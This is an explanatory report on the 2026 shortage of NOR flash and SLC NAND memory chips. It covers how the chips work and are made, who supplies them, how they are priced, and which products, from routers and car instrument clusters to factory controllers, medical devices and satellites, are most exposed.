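# The 2026 shortage of NOR flash and SLC NAND memory chips

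## What NOR flash and SLC NAND are, and how they are made and sold

NOR flash and SLC NAND are small memory chips that keep their contents without power. They hold the start-up code and critical data of routers, cars, factory controllers and servers, and both became scarce in 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, 18 September) that chipmakers were moving capacity from these chips to more profitable products, and that "severe undersupply" threatened everyday electronics.

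Both chips are old designs and make up a small part of the memory market. HKEX's *行業概覽* ("Industry Overview"), a chapter in the draft prospectus of the Chinese chip designer XTX Technology, puts world sales in 2024 at $2.8 billion for NOR flash and $2.1 billion for SLC NAND, together 7.2% of all flash memory. XTX paid the consultancy CIC to compile the figures, which is a reason to trust its counts of past sales more than its forecasts of growth. Nearly all the rest of the flash market is the NAND in phones, laptops and data-centre drives, which works on the same physics as SLC NAND but stores more bits in each cell.

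### How a cell holds a bit

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra gate. In an ordinary transistor, a voltage on the gate opens a channel that lets current flow. A flash cell adds a floating gate between this gate, called the control gate, and the channel. Insulating oxide surrounds the floating gate, and no wire connects to it. To write, the chip applies a high voltage that forces electrons through the thin oxide onto the floating gate. The oxide keeps them there for years without power. Their negative charge counteracts the control gate, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to conduct. To read the cell, the chip applies a voltage high enough to make an empty cell conduct but too low for a charged one. It reads current as 1 and no current as 0.

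(Some flash chips trap the electrons in a film of silicon nitride instead of a floating gate. The principle is the same.)

Erasing reverses the field and pulls the electrons back out. The chip erases a whole block of cells at once, 4 kilobytes or more, because separate erase circuits for every cell would take up too much silicon. So software can change a single 1 to a 0, but it has to erase the whole block to get the 1 back. Electrons also damage the oxide slightly each time they pass through it. Over many thousands of passes, the oxide leaks more and traps stray charge, until the readings for full and empty cells start to overlap. One round of writing and erasing is a program/erase (P/E) cycle, and the number of cycles a cell survives is its endurance.

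### Why the wiring matters

Everything so far applies to NOR flash and NAND flash alike. They differ in how the cells connect to each other.

In NOR flash, the memory cells are connected in parallel, each with its own contact to the bit line, the wire where the chip senses current. To read a cell, the chip raises the voltage on that cell's row and checks whether current flows. The current doesn't have to pass through other cells in the column, so a processor can read addresses in any order, and each read takes roughly a tenth of a microsecond. This is fast enough to run a program directly from the chip without first copying it to working memory, which is called execute-in-place (XIP).

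All those contacts take up room, so a NOR cell covers about ten squares, each as wide as the smallest feature the factory can print, while a NAND cell covers about four.

NAND flash saves space by joining its cells in series, in strings of several dozen or more, with one contact per string. To read one cell, the chip has to switch on all the others in the string so that current can pass through them. The current is weak and slow to sense. To compensate, the chip reads thousands of strings at once, fetching a whole page, typically 2 or 4 kilobytes, into a buffer and then sending it out quickly. Fetching the page takes about 25 microseconds. This works well when a processor needs the whole page, but is very inefficient when it needs only four bytes at a time from different places.

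SLC NAND erases and writes data faster than NOR flash. On the older of the NOR processes that the HKEX chapter describes, erasing a 64-kilobyte block takes about 250 milliseconds and writing a page takes 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds. With the usual 256-byte page, replacing one megabyte of firmware therefore takes over five seconds. A typical SLC NAND chip erases a larger block in about 3 milliseconds and writes 2 kilobytes at a time, so it can replace a megabyte in about a fifth of a second. This is why designers put code that rarely changes in NOR flash and use NAND for logs, settings and large software images.

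A device that uses NAND also needs error correction and a running list of blocks to avoid, because makers ship NAND with a small number of faulty blocks and more fail in use. Simple NOR systems can usually do without both. GigaDevice, a Beijing chip designer, sells a 1Gb NAND chip as an alternative for NOR users who need more capacity. GigaDevice's *GD5F1GM9 Series High Speed QSPI NAND Flash* names slow reading and bad-block management as the two problems the chip addresses.

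### One bit per cell, or several

SLC stands for single-level cell, which stores one bit using two charge levels, full and empty. Cells that store two, three and four bits are called MLC, TLC and QLC, and they need four, eight and sixteen levels. All the levels have to fit into roughly the same voltage range, so the gap between neighbouring levels in a QLC cell is about a fifteenth of the gap in an SLC cell. A charge leak too small to change the value of an SLC cell can therefore change the value of a QLC cell.

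The wide gap between SLC's two charge levels gives buyers the endurance they pay for, because the oxide can degrade for much longer before the levels blur. Evertiq's *Niche demand, MLC migration to drive SLC NAND prices up to 170%* (2026) gives SLC NAND an endurance of 100,000 program/erase (P/E) cycles, citing TrendForce, a Taipei research firm that supplies many of the press's figures on these chips. Typical ratings are a few thousand to ten thousand cycles for MLC and about a thousand for QLC. Estimates for TLC vary with the grade of chip. GII, a reseller of market research, gives a generous figure of more than 10,000 cycles for TLC in business servers, but even then SLC would last about ten times as long.

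A block rated for 100,000 cycles can be erased 27 times a day for ten years, while one rated for 3,000 cycles can be erased less than once a day over the same period. Software can extend the life of a chip with lower endurance by spreading the writes over many blocks. Modern solid-state drives do this very well because they have a powerful controller and spare capacity, but a cheap industrial board often has neither.

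NOR flash is about as durable as SLC NAND, so designers choose between them mostly on NOR's faster random reads and SLC NAND's cheaper capacity. The HKEX chapter gives around 100,000 cycles for the two established NOR processes and around 200,000 for a newer Chinese one called NORD. It puts data retention, the time that a cell keeps its charge unpowered, at about 20 years for the established processes and 50 for NORD. Those retention figures are for storage at 25°C. Heat and wear both speed up the leakage, so a well-used chip beside a car engine will keep its data for a much shorter time.

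### From power-on to running software

The difference shows most clearly in the first second after someone switches a device on.

When a motor controller with a NOR flash chip powers up, its processor fetches its first instruction from a fixed address, which the board's designer has mapped to the flash chip. A small interface circuit in the processor turns the request into a read command, the chip returns the instruction, and the processor executes it. The next instruction comes the same way. This early code sets the clocks, checks the hardware and starts the control program, which may run from the flash chip for as long as the power is on. The device needs working memory only for data that changes. A larger machine such as a server also starts from NOR flash, then initializes its main memory and loads the operating system from a drive. Blocks and Files' *More storage supply chain pain incoming*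 (2026) lists boot code, firmware and configuration data among the things that servers keep in NOR flash, and notes that such code can run in place without being copied to DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers.

In a home router with SLC NAND and no NOR flash, the processor cannot execute code directly from the NAND chip, because it fetches instructions individually and NAND is read in whole pages. It starts instead with a tiny program that its manufacturer permanently stored inside it. That program reads the first pages of the NAND chip into a small memory on the processor, checks them for errors and runs the code they contain. This code is only big enough to start the DRAM and copy a larger loader into it from NAND. The larger loader then copies the operating system into DRAM page by page, correcting errors and skipping bad blocks. From then on, the router's software runs from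 DRAM, and the NAND chip continues to store settings, logs and updates.

Many boards carry both chips, a small NOR flash for the first boot loader and a NAND chip for most of the software. Flash may cost very little compared with the processor, but a router or any other device built this way cannot start without the boot code that flash holds.

### Megabits and megabytes

Makers state the capacity, or density, of these chips in bits rather than the more familiar bytes. Eight bits make one byte, so dividing the stated number by eight gives the capacity in bytes.

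NOR flash and SLC NAND chips come in a wide range of capacities. GigaDevice sells NOR flash from 512Kb to 2Gb, according to 蘇 (2026) in *NOR Flash缺貨延燒！高容量價格恐再漲110% 最大推手是它們*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that relays TrendForce's research. HKEX's *業務*, the business chapter of XTX's prospectus, gives a combined range of 1Mb to 8Gb for the company's NOR flash and SLC NAND.

| Density | Capacity in bytes | Where it falls |
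|---|---|---|
| 512Kb | 64 kilobytes | Smallest NOR flash in GigaDevice's range |
| 64Mb | 8 megabytes | Ordinary NOR flash |
| 128Mb | 16 megabytes | Top of TrendForce's low-to-medium band for NOR flash |
| 256Mb | 32 megabytes | Start of high-density NOR flash |
| 1Gb | 128 megabytes | Large NOR flash, or small SLC NAND |
| 2Gb | 256 megabytes | Largest NOR flash in GigaDevice's range |
| 8Gb | 1 gigabyte | Large SLC NAND |

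In press reports, headline writers and translators sometimes write GB (gigabytes) when they mean Gb (gigabits), which overstates a chip's capacity eightfold. A story about "8GB SLC NAND" chips almost certainly means 8Gb, or one gigabyte.

TrendForce's *Contract Prices Surged More Than 100% in 1H26* (2026) reports that firmware in edge AI devices, which run AI models on the spot instead of in a data centre, once needed "only tens of megabytes" and has grown several times larger, driving demand for NOR flash of 256Mb and above. But 256Mb is 32 megabytes, which is already tens of megabytes, and firmware several times that size would need 1Gb or more. Either the writer meant megabits, or 256Mb is just the usual lower limit of the high-density category and the new demand is well above it. For servers, at least, the higher range is supported by remarks from Pei-Ming Chen, president of the Taiwanese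 memory maker Winbond, relayed by TrendForce (2026). He described the NOR flash in AI server racks growing from 64Mb to 512Mb, 1Gb and even 2Gb.

### How factories make them

Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes, or nodes, after a length in nanometres. The most advanced processors are made on nodes named 3nm or below, while NOR flash and SLC NAND are made on much older ones, which the industry calls mature nodes. Winbond's main NOR flash process is 45nm, and the company is moving towards 25nm and 20nm, 蘇 reports. According to the HKEX chapter, SLC NAND has moved from 40nm to the 30–39nm and 20–29nm ranges and is heading for 10–19nm.

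NAND makers spent years shrinking their cells in a single flat layer, now called 2D NAND, until the cells were too small to hold charge reliably. They then began stacking cells in layers. This 3D NAND gains capacity by adding layers, so the cells don't need to shrink. GII puts 3D NAND at about 87% of the NAND market in 2025 and mentions a 321-layer chip from the Korean maker SK hynix. Most SLC and MLC parts are still 2D NAND. NOR flash is also flat, although the Taiwanese maker Macronix is working on a stacked version that TrendForce describes as a likely source of growth for the company.

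Making flat (2D) NAND depends on printing fine features, while making 300-layer stacked (3D) NAND depends on depositing hundreds of films and etching very deep, narrow holes through them. A factory that converts a line from 2D to 3D therefore has to replace many of its machines, and it would have to replace them again to convert back.

A silicon wafer goes through several hundred steps and typically spends two to three months in the factory. Cutting, packaging and testing the chips adds some weeks. If a maker starts more wafers in January on a line it already has, customers get the extra chips in the spring. New capacity takes much longer because the maker has to install the machines and then raise the yield, which is the share of chips on each wafer that work. The part must then pass the customer's tests, called qualification, before it can go into a product. Moving an existing design to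 another factory causes some of the same delay. GigaDevice shifted part of its NOR flash production to factories outside China in 2026, and 蘇 reports that the settling-in period held down its output for the first half of the year.

A quicker way to make more chips is to fit more of them on each wafer. In the ideal case, a shrink from 38nm to 24nm would cut the area of a cell by 60% and give two and a half times as many cells per wafer. TrendForce found in July 2026 that none of the big SLC NAND suppliers planned new capacity in the near term. Evertiq reports that they were working on shrinks, yield and output per wafer instead. In NOR flash, Winbond had the largest growth in bits of any major maker in 2026 while starting few extra wafers.

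Different kinds of flash also compete for production capacity within the same company. Macronix gave most of its new 2026 capacity to NAND and to eMMC, a package that joins NAND flash to a controller chip, because those were even scarcer than NOR flash. According to 蘇, its NOR output therefore grew far less than its total capacity. TrendForce's *MLC Supply Cliff* instead describes Macronix as cutting NOR output to make more MLC NAND.

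### How makers sell them

Large buyers, such as car-parts makers and router companies, rarely pay the spot price, which is the price for immediate delivery on the open market, often through a broker. They negotiate contract prices with their suppliers, usually for about a quarter at a time. Spot prices react within days and can swing sharply on small volumes. Contract prices move later and cover far more of the chips, so they better reflect what product makers pay. The widely reported 2026 figures, which show both chips more than doubling in price within six months, are contract prices.

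Buyers have to worry about supply as well as price. When demand exceeds output, suppliers put customers on allocation, which limits how many chips each can buy regardless of how many it ordered. Suppliers can favor some customers over others. *Memory Chip Prices Surge as XTX Technology Rides Momentum* (Bai, 2026) reports that XTX sold 11.5 million units in the first quarter of 2026, 34.4% fewer than a year before, because it could not get enough wafers. It directed its limited supply to higher-value clients, and its revenue still rose 77.4%.

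Buyers can protect themselves with a long-term agreement (LTA), which commits both sides to volumes, and sometimes to prices, over several quarters or years. The buyer gets more secure supply, and the supplier gets some assurance that demand will last after it commits factory space. TrendForce expected suppliers of NOR flash and SLC NAND to rely more on such agreements, and on choosing which orders to accept, rather than on price rises alone. That would make the published price a poorer measure of scarcity, because a company without an agreement may be unable to get chips at that price.

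### Who makes them

Some memory companies own their factories. Others, called fabless companies, design chips and pay a contract manufacturer to make them. In 2024, companies with their own factories sold $3.5 billion of NOR flash and SLC NAND, and fabless companies sold $1.4 billion, according to the HKEX chapter. A fabless company cannot make its own wafers if its manufacturer does not supply enough, which was the problem XTX had.

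In TrendForce's September 2026 account, Winbond ranks first in NOR flash and GigaDevice second, with Macronix among the other main makers. Winbond and Macronix run their own factories, while GigaDevice is fabless. Germany's Infineon is strong in NOR flash for cars. Mordor Intelligence's *NOR快閃記憶體* mentions Infineon's SEMPER range, which is certified for the strictest grade of automotive safety.

GigaDevice gave its NOR flash share as 18.5% when it listed its shares in Hong Kong, citing the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, according to DealStreetAsia's *GigaDevice jumps 40% in Hong Kong debut amid China's chip self-sufficiency push*. Caixin Global's *GigaDevice Soars in Hong Kong Debut as AI Demand Lifts Memory Chipmakers* (2026) dates the figure to 2024. CIC's figures for that year are similar. CIC doesn't name XTX's rivals, but it describes one as a listed Beijing company, founded in 2005,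 that designs memory, microcontrollers and sensors, which is almost certainly GigaDevice. It puts that company's 2024 NOR flash sales at about $534 million, or 19% of a $2.8 billion market. The 18.5% figure therefore looks sound for 2024, and the market leader must have had a larger share, since GigaDevice ranked second. Shares in late 2026 could be quite different, because output and prices have changed unevenly since then.

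Market shares are less clear for SLC NAND. Bai names Micron of the United States and Kioxia of Japan as leaders, and says most of the multinationals have announced plans to stop or scale back their SLC NAND lines. Winbond and Macronix also make SLC NAND. CIC's 2024 figures leave about 78% of the market to companies with their own factories but do not break that share down by company. The largest fabless company had sales of $201 million, nearly 10% of the whole SLC NAND market. CIC describes it as an unlisted Hong Kong firm founded in 2019, which fits SkyHigh Memory. GigaDevice had about 2.5% and XTX 1.5%.

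The size of the SLC NAND market is uncertain. CIC forecast 2025 sales of $2.5 billion, while a later XTX filing cited by Bai gives $5.1 billion for that year. Prices rose late in 2025, but that alone seems too little to have doubled the annual total, and a change of definition is at least as likely an explanation. Market shares calculated from one total therefore can't safely be compared with sales from the other.

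The ranking is quite different for NAND as a whole, where the largest suppliers make SLC NAND only as a sideline. Counterpoint Research's *Global NAND Memory Market Share* (2026) gives Samsung 28% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix 19%, Micron 15%, Kioxia and China's YMTC 14% each, and SanDisk 11%.

### The AI memory boom

The shortage of these small chips came during the largest boom the memory industry has had. AI data centres need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makers stack and place beside AI processors, and huge numbers of solid-state drives full of dense NAND. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecast that memory sales would rise 248% in 2026 to $706 billion, with DRAM and NAND making up 99% of the total. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) estimated that contract prices would rise 90–95% for ordinary DRAM and 55–60%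 for NAND in the first quarter alone. By the second quarter, drives for business servers took 48% of all NAND bits shipped, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures in Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* (2026). Cloud companies accepted the higher prices and signed long-term agreements to secure supply, according to I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, and TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) found NAND in short supply throughout the year. With this much money in DRAM and dense NAND, large makers probably have little interest in small, flat chips. TrendForce (2026) put Kioxia's NAND revenue at about $10.7 billion for the second quarter of 2026, more than twice what the world spent on NOR flash and SLC NAND in all of 2024.

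## Which products depend on these chips

Most products that contain NOR flash or SLC NAND are ordinary machines, unrelated to AI data centres, that need to keep their software when the power is off. Designers choose the chip largely by how much software it has to hold. Small programs go into NOR flash, and larger ones go into SLC NAND, which costs less per bit. Beyond about a gigabyte, most designers use eMMC or a solid-state drive.

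Manufacturers switch from NOR flash to NAND at a lower capacity in cheap products. According to OpenWrt, a project that writes free software for routers, home routers with NOR flash typically have 4 to 16 megabytes of it, and those with NAND have 32 megabytes or more. Winbond puts the switch at 512Mb (64 megabytes) for car displays. It is probably higher there because car makers will pay more for a chip that starts quickly and rarely fails.

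### Home electronics

Routers show most clearly what these chips do, because hobbyists have mapped the flash memory of many models. An older TP-Link router, the TL-WR1043ND, has a single 8-megabyte (64Mb) NOR flash chip. With OpenWrt's software installed, the first 128 kilobytes hold the boot loader, the router's network address and the PIN for connecting new devices. The core of the operating system takes 1,280 kilobytes, and the other built-in programs take 1,536. The owner's settings and any added programs share 5,184 kilobytes.

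The last 64 kilobytes hold calibration data for the radio. Radio circuits vary slightly, so the maker measures each one and stores the corrections in flash. OpenWrt warns that the Wi-Fi driver will not start if this data is missing or corrupt.

A newer router, the OpenWrt One, uses both kinds of chip. Banana Pi's *BananaPi OpenWRT One*, the maker's specification, lists 256 megabytes of NAND for the boot loader and Linux, and 16 megabytes of NOR flash for a recovery boot loader. It doesn't give the type of NAND, but serial NAND chips of that size are almost always SLC. Simons (2025), in *arm64*, a proposed addition to the Linux kernel, set out how the factory divides the NOR chip:

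| Region of the NOR chip | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First boot loader | 256 kilobytes | Code that starts the working memory |
| Factory data, read-only | 768 kilobytes | Wi-Fi calibration and network addresses |
| Second boot loader | 512 kilobytes | Code that loads the recovery system |
| Recovery system | 12.5 megabytes | A small operating system for repairs |

*OpenWrt One* proposes a router that is almost impossible to destroy with a bad update. The router normally starts from its NAND chip. If an update ruins the software there, the owner can move a switch to start the router from the NOR chip, which holds a recovery system that can write a fresh copy to the NAND. An update cannot damage the recovery system because the NOR chip is write-protected unless the owner changes a jumper on the board.

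Without the NAND chip, only the recovery system would start. Linux could start from NAND if the NOR chip were missing, but it would not find the calibration data or the network addresses. Recovery can also fail. *OpenWRT One permanently bricked through OpenWRT 25.12 upgrade* describes a router that its owner could not get working again. In the posted log, the software counted 1,024 bad NAND blocks against an expected maximum of 40. With the usual 128-kilobyte blocks, that would be exactly half the chip, so a software error seems more likely than worn-out cells.

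Router makers can design routers that don't need a NOR chip. The Belkin RT3200 keeps its boot code and Wi-Fi calibration in one 128-megabyte NAND chip, according to notes by fcefyn-testbed, a project that tests OpenWrt on real routers. The prpl Foundation's *prpl Standard Flash Layout* (2024), which covers routers supplied by broadband companies, has one layout for plain NAND and another for eMMC. A company designing a new router can therefore choose which type of memory to use, although eMMC was also scarce in 2026.

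Like a router, a simple set-top box can run from NOR flash or SLC NAND, but one with an app store needs several gigabytes and usually has eMMC. Smart televisions also mostly use eMMC. In DIGITIMES's *Macronix restarts NT$22B capex to boost MLC eMMC and NOR flash output*, Macronix's president, Chih-Yuan Lu, described 4Gb to 32Gb (0.5 to 4 gigabytes) as the company's target range for consumer electronics, industrial controls and cars. Macronix's eMMC in this range uses MLC cells. The shortage of MLC NAND therefore threatens television makers more than the shortage of SLC NAND does, although some televisions also have a small NOR chip for boot code.

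Every PC motherboard needs firmware to start the processor and find the operating system. This firmware is usually stored in a 128Mb or 256Mb NOR chip. Without that chip, the fans may spin, but the screen stays blank and the operating system never loads. HotHardware's *Semiconductor Shock* warned that motherboard prices could rise as Macronix cut NOR flash production to make more MLC NAND. The rise would probably be small, since a board needs only one or two of these chips, which cost a small fraction of its price.

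Wearables and smart-home devices need much less memory. A Wi-Fi plug can't work without its NOR flash, commonly 16Mb or 32Mb, which stores its program, its network password and the keys that pair it with a phone. In battery-powered devices, size and power use matter more than capacity. Infineon's *SEMPER™ NOR flash family* includes a small, low-power version for wearables, and Macronix promoted a similar product for connected devices in DIGITIMES's *Macronix to Showcase Automotive and IoT Memory Solutions at electronica 2026* (2026). The simplest devices are unaffected by the shortage because their processors have enough flash built in.

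It is doubtful whether game consoles depend much on these chips. The best-known link is between Macronix and Nintendo, but it mainly involves read-only memory (ROM) for Switch game cartridges, which is neither NOR flash nor SLC NAND. The factory sets the contents of ROM, and nobody can rewrite them. TechSpot's *AI memory boom claims another victim* (2026) reports that Macronix is winding down its ROM business to make more flash, and that companies in the Rohm group also supply Nintendo. DIGITIMES reports that Macronix had become a Switch 2 supplier but does not specify the part. Nintendo raised the console's price as memory costs climbed, but most of the money spent on a console's memory goes to DRAM and dense NAND.

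### Network equipment

Switches and routers in offices, telephone exchanges and data centres work like a home router on a larger scale. NOR flash, typically 256Mb to 1Gb, holds the boot code, and SLC NAND, typically 1Gb to 8Gb, often holds the operating system, configuration and logs. Infineon's *HYPERFLASH™* page lists network routers and switches among the uses of its fast NOR chips, and TrendForce names high-end switches as a growing use of SLC NAND. The largest switches have a solid-state drive instead of SLC NAND but still boot from NOR flash.

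Makers of this equipment often store two complete copies of the software, so that a device can return to the old copy if an update fails. OpenWrt notes the same practice in newer home routers. Keeping a second copy makes the equipment safer but doubles the space the software needs.

A network switch that cannot read its boot code does not start, and everything connected through it goes offline. Operators can usually swap in a spare, so a shortage mainly makes them wait longer for new equipment. In *AI upgrades intensify high-capacity NOR Flash shortages*, Han expected the amount of NOR flash in each AI server and switch to multiply. Makers of network equipment therefore want many of the same high-density parts as makers of AI servers.

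### Cars

A modern car has dozens of small computers, and many of them have their own flash chip. Slides from the Flash Memory Summit (2018) show NOR flash in the camera, radar, lidar and ultrasonic systems a car uses to detect its surroundings. The chip holds the code that starts the processor and interprets the sensor's signals. If a front camera cannot load that code, the car loses lane-keeping and perhaps automatic braking, and it should warn the driver. The code grows as these functions become more complex, and TrendForce reports that driver assistance and digital cockpits are increasing demand for high-density NOR flash.

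Software updates also increase the amount of memory a car needs. Car makers now send new firmware over the air, and a car cannot safely overwrite its only copy of a program while running it. Infineon's *Automotive instrument cluster* page describes combining a controller's built-in memory with external NOR flash, so that the car can run its current software while it writes the new version. If the new version passes its checks, the controller can switch to it at the next start. The chips also need security features, because someone who tampered with this memory could change how the car behaves. Electronic Design's *NOR Flash Handles Secure, ASIL D Automotive Apps* (2026) covers a Macronix product for safety-critical car systems.

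Evertiq's *Denso selects Cypress' Automotive MCUs and Flash Memories* reports that the Japanese parts maker Denso chose serial NOR flash from Cypress for the 2017 Toyota Camry's instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel. Infineon later bought Cypress. According to eeNews Europe, the cluster came with a 4.2-inch or 7-inch screen, so this was ordinary equipment in one of the world's best-selling cars.

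Infineon's *TRAVEO™ T2G Cluster 6M Lite Kit user guide* (2025) describes a test board for engineers who design instrument clusters. The board has a graphics controller, 64 megabytes (512Mb) of NOR flash and 8 megabytes (64Mb) of working memory. Production clusters may differ, but the board gives a fair idea of how much NOR flash they use relative to working memory. Qt's *Infineon TRAVEO T2G* page lists a related controller with about 4 megabytes of built-in flash and support for up to 256 megabytes of external NOR flash.

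Pictures take up most of this space. Infineon lists a maximum screen size of 1,920 by 720 pixels for this family of controllers. At four bytes per pixel, one full-screen picture takes 5.5 megabytes, so a 64-megabyte chip could hold only about twelve. Designers therefore compress the pictures and store them in pieces, such as a dial face, a set of warning icons and the needle in many positions. The controller fetches the pieces as it needs them and assembles the screen. Its 8 megabytes of working memory cannot hold all the pieces at once, so it has to keep reading them from NOR flash for as long as the car is on.

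Start-up places the heaviest demand on the memory. Winbond says car makers want the display working within a second, and it lists a top reading speed of 50 megabytes per second for its serial NOR chips. Reading all 64 megabytes at that speed takes 1.3 seconds, so the designer has to load the first screen before anything else or buy a faster chip. Infineon's HYPERFLASH chips read 333 megabytes per second and would finish in a fifth of a second.

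Without the NOR chip, the display stays dark. The engine might run, but no car maker can sell a car that doesn't show its speed or a brake warning. A damaged chip may be more dangerous, because the display could light up and show the wrong information. Mandaliya (2019) demonstrated this in *Designing ISO 26262-Compliant HMI Graphics and Storage for Automotive Clusters* by storing a deliberately corrupted headlight icon with the error-correction data for the correct one. The icon came out fuzzy until error correction was switched on and the chip repaired it. Mandaliya worked for Cypress, which sold the chip, but car makers do have to guard against this fault. The industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, covers brake warnings and gear indicators, and the instrument cluster has to detect a wrong picture and alert the driver.

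Luxury cars need more memory than NOR flash can provide at a reasonable price. 42how's teardown *Disassembly of Audi's first-generation LCD instrument cluster* (2020) lists 4 gigabytes plus 64 megabytes of storage for one 12.3-inch display. The 4 gigabytes match an SK hynix eMMC part in the list of components, and the 64 megabytes are probably a 512Mb NOR chip. The text is a machine translation with at least one obvious error in its memory figures, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, Audi's supplier added dense storage and kept the small chip.

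Winbond recommends SLC NAND for the cars in between. It claims that serial NAND costs less than half as much per bit as NOR flash at 512Mb and above. Its 1Gb chip fits the same space on the board and keeps data for ten years at 70°C after 10,000 program/erase cycles. Winbond makes both kinds of memory and wrote this to promote a new chip. It concedes that car designers are encouraged to build on what they already have because new parts are expensive to test and approve.

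### Factory controllers and robots

A factory controller reads sensors and switches motors, valves and heaters on and off, often many times a second. NOR flash holds the controller's boot code and control program. SLC NAND suits data that the controller writes repeatedly, such as production counts, alarms and the last known state of the machine. Densities range from a few tens of megabits of NOR flash in a motor drive to several gigabits of SLC NAND in a controller with a screen. Infineon lists factory automation as a use for its fast NOR flash, and Macronix has announced fast NOR flash and eMMC for advanced industrial controls, according to DIGITIMES.

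Designers pay for SLC because it withstands this constant writing. A controller that saves one 2-kilobyte page every second to a 1Gb chip, spreading the writes evenly, fills the chip in about 18 hours and then has to start erasing. At that rate, cells that survive 3,000 erase cycles would wear out in about six years, while many factory machines run for fifteen or twenty. Cells that survive 100,000 cycles would last about two centuries, which leaves plenty of margin for heat, uneven writing and heavier use.

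A robot may need several of these chips because it has a main computer and may also have separate processors for its joints, cameras and safety system, each with its own firmware. TrendForce reports that AI in factories, robots and self-driving warehouse vehicles has increased demand for SLC NAND, and 蘇 cites its view that robots are among the edge AI devices whose firmware is growing. TrendForce gives no robot or chip counts for either claim. Robots may well be a fast-growing use of these chips, but there are probably far more ordinary controllers already in use.

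When a controller loses its program, the machine stops, and a whole production line may stop with it. A shortage of one chip can also keep a new factory from opening, because the maker cannot finish the controller it needs. Fleischer (2026), in *How AI Broke the Memory Market*, warns of higher minimum orders and longer waits for older parts such as SLC NAND. High minimums especially hurt industrial firms because some build only a few thousand of each model a year.

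### Medical devices

Infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners all store firmware, settings and event records that a hospital may have to examine later. Small battery-powered devices can use the same sort of NOR flash as other portable electronics. TrendForce probably overstates the case when it calls SLC NAND "irreplaceable" in medical imaging. A CT scanner keeps its images on ordinary drives, so its SLC NAND most likely holds software, calibration data and temporary records. The maker could use another kind of memory for these, but would have to retest the device and might need a regulator's approval.

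In October 2026, Macronix's chairman, Miin Wu, said the company was the world's largest supplier of flash for medical use (黃, 2026, *前三季賺逾一股本！旺宏第三季EPS 5.52元創新高 NAND營收占比超車NOR*). He did not give a breakdown by device or density. A medical device should check its program when it starts and not operate if the program is damaged. This protects the patient from a malfunction, but the hospital can't use the device until someone repairs it.

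### Satellites and aircraft

Satellites use NOR flash to start their main chips quickly and to keep a backup of the firmware, according to TrendForce research relayed by 蘇. No technician can reach a satellite in orbit, so if radiation or a failed update damages the working copy of the firmware, the satellite has to reload it from the onboard backup. If the backup is gone too, the operator may lose the satellite.

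Satellite ground antennas also contain NOR flash, which stores the software they run and its updates. The big internet constellations have thousands of satellites and millions of antennas, so most of the chips in this group are probably on the ground. A rooftop antenna is much like an outdoor router, and its maker can buy much the same parts.

Chips used in space have to tolerate radiation and extreme temperature swings, and 蘇 reports that these requirements favour Taiwanese and American makers over newer competitors. Aircraft electronics also need chips that work across a wide temperature range and have a long service life. TrendForce lists aerospace as a use of both chips, NOR flash for its reliability and SLC NAND for data that must not change, and lists defence electronics as another use of SLC NAND. If a flight computer fails its start-up checks, the aircraft normally stays on the ground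 until engineers replace the unit. Airlines may need spare units for decades after the first delivery.

### Where one supplier's chips go

Macronix reports its sales by use, which gives a rough idea of how these groups compare. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$24.2 billion, about $750 million. By chip type, NAND made up 47% of that and NOR flash 46%, according to 黃. A year earlier, NOR flash had made up 52%, ROM 26% and NAND 16% (Taipei Times, 2025).

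| Macronix, third quarter of 2026 | Share of that chip's revenue | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| NAND for communications | 52% | NT$5.9 billion |
| NAND for consumer electronics | 23% | NT$2.6 billion |
| NAND for computing | 10% | NT$1.1 billion |
| NOR flash for computing | 47% | NT$5.2 billion |
| NOR flash for industrial, medical and aerospace | 16% | NT$1.8 billion |

These figures are shares of Macronix's revenue, not of the chips it shipped. Computing's share would be smaller in a count of chips, because a 1Gb server chip brings in far more revenue than a small chip for a smart plug. The figures also don't represent the whole market, because Macronix sells an unusual mix of chips. Its mainstream NOR product was already 512Mb in November 2025, according to TrendForce, while other makers sell many more small chips for consumer goods.

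The NAND figures also don't show how much SLC NAND went to communications customers, because they include eMMC. eMMC made up 53% of Macronix's NAND revenue and communications made up 52%, so in principle every sale to communications customers could have been eMMC. That is very unlikely, given how many routers and switches use SLC NAND.

For NOR flash, the computing share covers both PCs and servers. Macronix said that it was giving data-centre customers priority and that this left less supply for other uses. It was still serving industrial, medical and aerospace customers, though. NOR sales for those uses rose 48% in one quarter, faster than for any other use, and their share grew from 13% to 16%. Higher prices may explain much of that increase, so these customers may not have received more chips. Wu said Macronix would keep concentrating on industrial, automotive and medical customers.

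### Which products are most exposed

A product is exposed to the shortage if its maker might not be able to get the chip or might have to pay far more for it. The ranking below is a judgement based on four factors. The product lifetimes are typical ranges, and individual products vary widely.

| Rank | Product group | Density needed | Product life | Freedom to change parts | Buying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
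| 1 | Factory controllers and robots | Low to high, often both chips | 10–20 years | Low | Low, with many small firms |
| 2 | Medical devices | Low to high | 10 years or more | Very low | Low volumes, but able to pay |
| 3 | Cars | High, often 256Mb or more of NOR flash | 10–15 years | Low | High |
| 4 | Satellites and aircraft | High, often in special grades | 5–30 years | Very low | Low volumes, but able to pay |
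| 5 | Network equipment | High, often both chips | 5–10 years | Medium | Medium to high |
| 6 | Home routers, set-top boxes and televisions | Up to 128Mb of NOR flash, or 1Gb and above of NAND | 3–7 years | Medium | Mixed |
| 7 | PC motherboards | 128Mb to 256Mb of NOR flash | 3–7 years | High | Medium to high |
| 8 | Wearables and smart-home devices | Mostly 128Mb or less of NOR flash | 2–5 years | High | Mixed |

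A product's exposure to the shortage depends partly on chip density, because the shortage was easing for low-density chips. 蘇 reports that in September 2026 TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to relieve the market for NOR flash of 128Mb and below, especially in consumer goods, while 256Mb and above stayed short. Wearables and smart-home devices are therefore the least exposed. Many home routers also benefit, but those with SLC NAND do not.

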